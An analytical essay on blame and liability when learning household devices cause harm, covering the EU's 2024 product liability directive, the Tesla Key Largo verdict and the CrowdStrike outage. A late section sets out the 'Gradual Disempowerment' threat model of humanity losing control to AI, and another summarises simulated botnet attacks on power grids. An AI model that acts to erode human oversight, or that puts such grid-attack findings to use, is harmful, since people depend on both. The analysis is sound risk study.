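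To support the third premise, Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from passenger traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error doesn't show that anyone built it badly. In a more worrying example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a small child while running around the apartment.

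He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

The third premise is the weakest. The maker of a heating controller can foresee that lowering the temperature until somebody complains will make some bedrooms too cold, though it can't predict that one bedroom will be at 13°C at four in the morning on 10 February. People are commonly responsible for harm of a kind they could foresee, even if they couldn't foresee the particular case. A driver who reads messages at the wheel is responsible for hitting a cyclist she never knew was there. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. His argument is stronger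 for a device that rewrites its own software, because the maker may be unable to foresee even the kind of harm.

### Does the gap exist?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. After an accident, people look for someone to blame, but they also ask for explanations and try to change how others behave in future. This is a fair description of what people do, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who asked whether anyone could justly take the blame.

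Peter Königs is less categorical. He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when one arises and why it would be bad, and he thinks the main worries about their consequences can be answered. His challenge is useful for household devices because, if the maker compensates the victim and corrects the controller, it isn't obvious what anyone gains by finding someone to blame, though engineers who expect blame may take more care.

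Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps, only control gaps, in which a machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of what is morally acceptable. They think a harm is either blameless, like the loss of the vehicle on Mars, or indirectly the fault of the designers, makers or regulators who allowed the machine to be too risky. Their view shifts attention from the aftermath of an accident to the machine's design, which fits the heating controller well. A minimum bedroom temperature would close the control gap, whoever would otherwise have been blamed. But people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so disputes about blame may become disputes about that standard.

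Santoni de Sio and Mecacci keep the idea of a gap but divide it into four. The examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example with a learning heating controller |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No engineer was careless, and nobody at home knew the room was cold |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the behaviour to the people it affects | Neither the owner nor the help desk knows why the nights got colder |
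| Public accountability | An institution that can explain it to citizens | A city fitted the controllers in its flats and can't explain them to tenants |
| Active responsibility | Someone who knows that preventing the harm is their job | The engineers leave safe settings to the owner, who leaves them to the maker |

Matthias was mainly describing the culpability gap. Separating the gaps helps because each needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can leave the others open. For example, punishing an engineer wouldn't give the tenants an explanation. The active responsibility gap is probably the most important in a home, because closing it prevents injuries. This gap is also close to a failure of the tracing condition.

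Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic has proposed sharing responsibility with the system itself. She treats responsibility as a practical way of regulating behaviour, so an intelligent device can be responsible for its tasks within a network that also includes its designers and users. On this view, the device should detect its own harmful behaviour, correct it and learn from it, but it doesn't need to feel guilt. These are good design goals, but engineers can pursue them without calling the device responsible. A device can't pay a hospital bill, and its maker could deflect claims by blaming the "responsible" device.

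### Blame for the nearest person

When it is unclear who is responsible for harm, people usually blame someone anyway. The blame often falls on the person closest to an automated system, even though that person had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person absorbs blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

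One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and mishandled the aircraft. They had little practice at this kind of flying because the automation normally did it, as Bainbridge had warned. Many accounts nevertheless stressed pilot error.

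In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, as a person in a moral crumple zone can be. The objection is that she alone faced criminal punishment for a failure that the company's engineering and supervision had helped cause.

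If a grandmother falls ill in a cold bedroom after her heating controller proposes a new timetable, relatives may ask why her daughter, who has the app, tapped "OK". Yet people often approve things they never asked for, as Yan's experiment with an AI assistant showed, and makers know this when they add an approval button.

### A crash in Florida

A US jury divided the blame between a driver and a maker. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee's Tesla Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour on Autopilot while he bent down to look for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The case concerns how much a maker can leave to the person it expects to supervise, rather than learning, because Autopilot hadn't rewritten itself.

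Ordinary product liability law applied here. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge let the jury consider two possible design defects: drivers could turn Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, and it arguably did too little to keep them attentive. After repeated warnings, the car locked McGee out of Autopilot, but only until he put it in park and back into drive. It had locked him out 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

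The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 November it was still asking the appeals court to cancel the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

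It also shows how much can depend on a device's records. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the car uploaded a detailed record to Tesla's servers just after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have this data. In 2024 a hacker working for the lawyers recovered it from a copy of the car's computer, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The judge didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering it.

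A log can establish what a device detected without settling who should have acted on it. In this case, the data showed that the car had detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the recording proved that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the victims' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn the driver.

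### What the EU directive changes

EU lawmakers have made it easier to claim against the maker. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage they suffered, but not that anyone was careless. Liability therefore no longer depends on the control and foresight in Matthias's first premise. This secures compensation but leaves the culpability gap open, since a maker may have to pay even if all its engineers did their jobs well.

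An EU directive of 1985 already imposed liability without fault. But makers could escape it by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the sale, which is easy to argue when a device learns. The new directive largely removes this defence for software. Under it, a maker keeps control of a product for as long as the maker can supply updates, and can't use the defence if the defect comes from software under its control or from a missing safety update.

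Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud. A digital service that a device needs for one of its functions, such as a server that calculates a heating timetable, counts as a component if the maker controls it. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which is close to a direct reply to Matthias.

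The directive also protects people in the moral crumple zone. If it had applied in Key Largo, and a court had found Autopilot defective, McGee's two-thirds share of the blame wouldn't have reduced what Tesla owed the victims. The only mistakes that can reduce a maker's liability are those made by the injured person or someone they are responsible for. Makers also can't contract out of liability. But the directive provides for compensation, not punishment, so Tesla would probably have paid far less in total.

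The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A family can't use it to claim for a large gas bill or an uncomfortable winter.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove fault in claims about AI, for example against a landlord who misused a system. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Such claims now depend on each country's law.

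### Which rules apply, and where

The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. Because this depends on when each unit went on the market, two identical controllers on the same street may fall under different laws. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that an older controller may come under the new rules if it is substantially modified or updated after 9 December 2026.

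Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 states as under way, and 13, including France and Spain, as reporting no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so at least three states are ready. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government expects to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December.

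The delays matter because a directive binds states, not companies. In a country that hasn't yet passed a law to implement the directive, an injured person generally can't sue a maker under the directive itself. Judges there have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

The UK still uses rules based on the 1985 directive. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed that software and AI should count as products, and it is taking comments until 14 January 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

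### A cold bedroom in court

An invented case shows how the directive would work. In January 2027 a woman in Germany buys a new heating controller that learns from corrections, for the house she shares with her 84-year-old mother. The mother never touches the dial, so over the following winter the controller gradually lowers her bedroom's night temperature from 18°C to 13°C. In February 2028 an ambulance takes the mother to hospital with hypothermia.

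The mother can claim even though she didn't buy the controller, because the directive protects anyone who suffers the damage. She has to show that the controller was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. She could argue that people expect a heating controller not to let an occupied bedroom get dangerously cold unless someone chooses that, and she could cite the World Health Organization's recommendation of at least 18°C indoors. The directive also requires courts to consider the particular needs of the people a product is for, and many buyers of heating controllers live with elderly relatives.

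The manual's advice that owners set a minimum temperature probably wouldn't protect the maker, since under the preamble warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. The preamble also treats a user's lapses of concentration as foreseeable, at least with machinery. The daughter's failure to check the app wouldn't reduce her mother's compensation, because her mother isn't responsible for her.

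The maker has one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the maker's engineers knew. In 2013, researchers described thermostats that misread their owners, so this defence would very likely fail. Some countries may also exclude it for certain products.

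### The records the case needs

All of this depends on showing what the controller did, and the mother was asleep.

| Question for the court | Record that would answer it | How the record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| How cold was the bedroom? | Temperature readings, with the time and the sensor used | The software had replaced a faulty bedroom sensor with the one in the hall |
| Who or what lowered the temperature? | Each change, marked as made by a person, by learning, by an update or by another company's service | The log shows the new setting but not its source |
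| What had the controller learned? | Saved copies of the learned settings and the software version | The controller has relearned since, or a technician has reset it |
| Did anyone receive a warning? | The messages sent, to whom, and any replies | The only message went to the daughter's old phone |
| Did the heating respond? | Commands to the boiler, with confirmation that it carried them out | The log records commands but not results, so an open window or a broken boiler could explain the cold |

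Storage isn't a serious obstacle. If the controller made a 50-byte record every ten minutes, ten years of records for one room would take up

6 × 24 × 365 × 10 × 50 bytes ≈ 26 megabytes

which is about the size of a few photographs. Privacy is harder, because the same log could show when the mother gets up at night. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the detailed readings for a few months and only the changes and their sources for longer. Neither should be open to everyone with the app.

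The evidence is also easy to destroy by accident. When the mother comes home, her daughter will turn up the heating, and the controller will begin to learn again. If a technician then restores the factory settings, the learned timetable may disappear. In the Florida case, an expert warned that switching on the car's computer could start automatic processes that endanger the record. A controller should have a command that saves a sealed copy of its logs and learned settings before anyone repairs it.

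The daughter can use the Data Act to get the raw readings and dial changes before going to court, though perhaps not the learned timetable. To get any other evidence, the mother must first sue and show that her claim is plausible. The court can then order the maker to hand over what is relevant. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, a German consumer federation called for a right to evidence before a lawsuit. According to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for it, because the prospect of a court order would already encourage makers to cooperate. His argument is less convincing for makers with embarrassing logs.

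Germany's final act didn't adopt the federation's proposal, but it does let courts order evidence from third parties, as A&O Shearman explain. This could matter a lot if another company runs the controller's servers. If a log or program contains trade secrets, an independent expert can examine it without initially showing it to the other side.

### Where proof could fail

The directive uses presumptions, which the maker can rebut, to make up for missing evidence. If the maker refuses to hand over logs that it has, the court presumes that the controller was defective. If the maker never kept logs, that rule doesn't apply, and their absence leads to a presumption of a defect only if the law required the product to keep them. The AI Act's logging duties probably don't cover a heating controller. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record some security-related activity, but only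 from December 2027, after the daughter bought her controller.

The directive partly offsets a maker's apparent incentive to record as little as possible. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the mother need only show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker then has to rebut that presumption, which is hard without logs. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from this test, which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

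Medical proof could also fail. With hypothermia, the mother's case is strong, because a court presumes the causal link when an injury is typical of the defect. Suppose instead that she had pneumonia, which elderly people also get in warm rooms. If 2 in 100 people like her go to hospital with pneumonia in a winter with a warm bedroom, and 3 in 100 with a cold one, the chance that the cold caused her illness is roughly

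(3 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 33%

If the risk in a cold bedroom were 6 in 100, the chance would be 67%. These figures are invented. The directive doesn't put a number on "likely", but a court would probably find 33% too low unless her doctors had other evidence.

A claim can also fail because it comes too late. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, and a heating controller can last fifteen. If the controller began cutting the night heating in its eleventh winter, the mother would usually have no claim. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and continuous learning can count as one. But unless product safety rules set another test, the maker must not have foreseen the change in its original risk assessment, and the change must increase the risk or create a new one. A maker that had listed colder nights as a possible result of learning could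 therefore escape liability in the eleventh year, while one that hadn't thought of them might still have to pay. This rule suits a factory that rebuilds old machines much better than a device that changes a little every week.

The hardest case is one in which no single product is defective. Suppose the controller mistakes a robot vacuum cleaner in the hall for the mother and stops heating her bedroom. The directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products in a smart home. If both products were defective, she could claim the full amount from either maker. But if neither maker could reasonably have foreseen the combination, a court might find no defect in either product, and she would get nothing from either maker. The directive allows member states to compensate such victims through special funds but doesn't require them to.

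## Could lost control over many small devices add up to a catastrophe?

Small losses of control can add up to a serious disaster, but there is little evidence that household devices alone could cause a lasting catastrophe. The evidence is strongest for simultaneous failure, because one faulty update has already disabled millions of computers. Attackers have also hijacked huge numbers of household devices, but researchers have used only simulations to study whether such attacks could black out a country, and the results conflict. The idea that people will gradually lose the ability to regain control is mostly theory, and very little of that theory concerns devices.

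In February 2016, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* that sensors are the robot's eyes and ears, and that the motors, valves and switches that act on the world are its hands and feet. Its brain is the computing in between, much of it in the cloud. The whole stays on even when people turn off small pieces. Schneier expected this robot to be mostly benign. Companies, governments and owners would each control parts of it, so no single mind would direct it, and billions of interactions between the parts would make its behaviour unpredictable. He thought no existing US agency could deal with it and called for a new department of technology policy.

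The comparison captures how devices form a system nobody planned, but it exaggerates how much they act together. A million heating controllers with different timetables rarely make the same mistake on the same night. They become dangerous as a group when something, such as a shared update or an attacker, makes them all do the same thing at once.

### When everything fails at once

The timing of failures matters because technicians can visit only so many homes a day. Suppose a town has 100,000 heating controllers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given night. If the failures are unrelated, about 100 controllers fail each night, and technicians who can visit 500 homes a day easily keep up.

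Now suppose one company makes all the controllers, and each night it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending out an update that disables them all. The average is still 100 failures a night, but the town has no failures for years and then loses all its heating at once. The technicians need 200 days to visit every home.

Something similar happened to business computers on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its software. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. It still caused major disruption because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. GeekWire reported that airlines were still recovering the next day.

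According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update that caused the crash was a file of patterns for recognising attacks, not a new program. The file format allowed for 21 pieces of information, but the software already on the computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 items.

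Earlier success made the company less careful. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that it released the file partly because it trusted the checking program and because previous files of this type had worked. Cautious customers could choose to run a version of the main software one or two releases old, but this didn't protect them because the setting didn't apply to pattern files. Makers of household devices can also change a device's behaviour by sending new data or settings, so an owner who controls only software updates may miss important changes.

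### Why people had to repair the machines by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this helped only computers that had not yet received it. Its software loads early in Windows startup, so an affected machine could crash before it downloaded a correction. Somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the basics, and delete the file. Staff had to do this on each computer separately unless they found a way to automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

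CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages compare the total number of installations online with the total before the update. Both totals include machines that never crashed, so the percentages probably overstate how quickly the crashed ones recovered.

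Organisations managed this with IT departments and hundreds of Microsoft engineers, neither of which households would have. Most household devices matter much less than an airline's computers, but if a town lost its heating in January, it would be an emergency within a day.

### Does automatic recovery help?

Microsoft has since added a tool to Windows 11 that might have shortened the outage. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* explains that when a computer repeatedly fails to start, it opens a small separate recovery system, connects to the internet and searches Windows Update for a repair. If it finds one, it installs the repair and restarts. Microsoft calls the tool "best-effort" and says it may not fix every problem.

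The tool is on by default for home computers but off for those that organisations manage, which were most of the ones CrowdStrike's update hit. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, adds that the tool can't repair anything until Microsoft publishes a fix. Many disks are encrypted, so staff may still have to visit machines to enter recovery keys.

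A shared update can also damage the recovery system. After Microsoft's October 14, 2025 security update, USB keyboards and mice stopped working in the recovery system, though they still worked in Windows. People whose computers then failed to start couldn't use these devices to choose a repair. Microsoft fixed the fault in a later update, but that was little help to those who could no longer start Windows.

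On balance, automatic recovery probably reduces the risk. Windows Update could already change all these computers, so automatic recovery gives Microsoft little new power over them, and it acts only when a machine has failed. But it depends on Microsoft, the internet and the recovery system all working during a crisis. A local copy of an earlier state would avoid the wait for a published fix. In June 2026, Microsoft released a tool that returns a PC to an earlier state, as Vargas (2026) describes in *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*. A heating controller with both automatic recovery and a local copy would have two ways to recover, as long as one bad update couldn't disable both.

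### Devices in an attacker's hands

A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. In 2016, the Mirai botnet used about 600,000 devices, including cameras and home routers, to overload internet servers. Later botnets have been much larger. In July 2025, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which it said had infected more than 10 million devices, many of them cheap television boxes.

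The physical harm a botnet can do depends partly on how much power each device uses and where the devices are, as well as how many there are. Ten million television boxes spread across many countries would use 50 megawatts if each used 5 watts. An electric water heater uses about 5,000 watts, so 10,000 of them in a single city would use the same amount.

This is why power grid researchers worry about heaters and air conditioners. Grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance, and their plans assume that millions of households won't all change their electricity use at once. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated what might happen if an attacker caused such a change. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* with a more detailed simulation of a larger grid.

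| Study | Simulated grid | Hijacked devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Small model based on the western US | 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters, raising demand by 30% | All generators shut down |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland at its summer peak in 2008 | 210,000 air conditioners, raising demand by 1% | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand goes unmet |
| Huang and colleagues | A North American region with more than 5,000 connection points | More than 8 million air conditioners | The grid splits into separate parts and some customers lose power, but there is no general blackout |

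The first result is less alarming than it sounds because the modeled grid is small. At 1,000 watts each, 90,000 air conditioners use 90 megawatts. If that is 30% of demand, total demand in the model is only about 300 megawatts, while Soltan and colleagues put the US winter peak at about 500,000 megawatts. The Polish result is more worrying, because the attacker would need air conditioners equal in number to only 1.5% of the country's households.

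Huang and colleagues found that the earlier simulations had left out equipment that protects real grids. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down. Before they slow enough to shut down, automatic switches reduce demand to match supply by disconnecting selected blocks of customers, sparing hospitals and other critical users. Overloaded power lines can also keep running for a while before protective equipment disconnects them, which gives the grid time to adjust. When the researchers repeated the earlier attacks on their larger grid, none caused a blackout.

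The reply is more convincing than the original study because it models the grid in more detail, but its findings are only partly reassuring. Each separated part of the grid would be more vulnerable to the next fault. Deliberate power cuts that spare hospitals could still harm someone who relies on a ventilator at home. The reply also covers only one region, and homes have since acquired more heat pumps and car chargers. It suggests that a national blackout is unlikely, but local power cuts remain quite plausible.

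A similar surge could happen without an attacker. Suppose a million controllers each learn to turn on a 3-kilowatt heat pump at midnight, when electricity gets cheaper. Demand would rise by 3,000 megawatts within a minute, even though every controller was doing what its owner wanted.

### Losing the ability to take control back

A catastrophe could also happen gradually, with no single moment of failure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. They start by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and companies serve consumers who have wages to spend. A government funded by taxes on workers has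 more reason to educate them and listen to them than one funded by oil revenue.

If AI did most of the work, this need for people would fade. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. As people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others too. For example, AI companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. A government that shared out AI profits might keep people fed, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

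Hardly any of this argument applies to household devices, because it depends on AI replacing human workers, and a family that lets software run its heating still has its wages and votes. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that machines will soon take over, and that mechanism does apply. In heating, installers might stop learning to set up a system by hand, shops might stop selling plain thermostats, and builders might stop fitting valves that people can turn. Each decision would save money. After thirty years, a government that wanted homes to work without the makers' servers might find that it had neither the parts nor the skilled workers to do it. It matters less if individual owners lose practice, because they can still call someone who knows how the system works.

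Critics doubt the larger argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such an outcome is about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also argues that handing decisions to AI that shares human goals could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Finally, it asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

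Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest, strikes and new laws. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects the United States, China and the EU to develop differently, which would make a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely. But he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause severe conflict.

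Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that AI could help governments predict and stop protests, and that economic pressure would weaken resistance. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. His objection therefore makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

For devices, the critics have the better case, at least for now. A plain thermostat is simple, and a country that regretted abandoning it could probably start making it again within a few years. The danger would be greater if many services came to depend on the same devices, because replacing the devices would then disrupt those services. Nobody seems to have measured how common this dependence is. A useful figure would be the share of homes whose heating could run for a week without the internet.

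### What limits the harm

Using several suppliers limits how much can fail at once. In the table, the town again has 100,000 controllers, and each supplier has an equal share of the market and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous update each night.

| Makers | Homes affected by one bad update | Average time between bad updates | Time to visit every affected home | Average time between nights when all makers fail together |
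|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.7 years | 200 days | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1.4 years | 100 days | About 2,700 years |
| 4 | 25,000 | 8 months | 50 days | About 2.7 billion years |

With more makers, failures are more frequent but smaller. The last column is far too optimistic, because it assumes the makers have nothing in common. Four brands that share a cloud company or a piece of software could all fail on the same night. The CrowdStrike case shows the benefit of real differences between systems, since the faulty file didn't affect Mac or Linux computers. An organisation that used several operating systems could have kept some of its work going, though it would have paid more for support and training.

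Staged updates, which go to a small group of devices first, limit the damage a faulty update from any one supplier can do. CrowdStrike now stages updates to its pattern files and lets customers choose when and where to install them. A first release to 1% of the affected machines might have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Staging also delays protection for the remaining devices, which matters more for these files than for most updates because they exist to stop new attacks quickly.

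Manual fallbacks help whatever the cause of the failure, and they matter most when there are too few technicians. A radiator valve that someone can turn by hand keeps a home warm until a technician repairs the controller. The fallback must not depend on the software that failed, as the recovery system without a working keyboard showed. Households also need to practise using it, and could do so by turning off their internet connection for one evening each autumn and checking that they can still heat the house. Makers could also prevent sudden surges in electricity demand by building in a random delay of a few minutes before a heater starts, using a simple timer that updates can't change.

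Long-lived devices also need cryptography that their makers can replace. If an attacker learned to forge the maker's digital signature during a heating controller's fifteen-year life, they could send false updates to every unit. The maker can prevent this by switching to a stronger signature method, but only if the hardware allows the change and the maker still supports the product.

The replacement also has to come early, because the device uses the old method to check the update that installs the new one. The certificates that protect most Windows computers during start-up were due to expire in June 2026, and Microsoft began replacing them months earlier. A self-repairing device might respond to a later fault by restoring an old version that still accepts the broken method, so its reference state has to change along with the cryptography.
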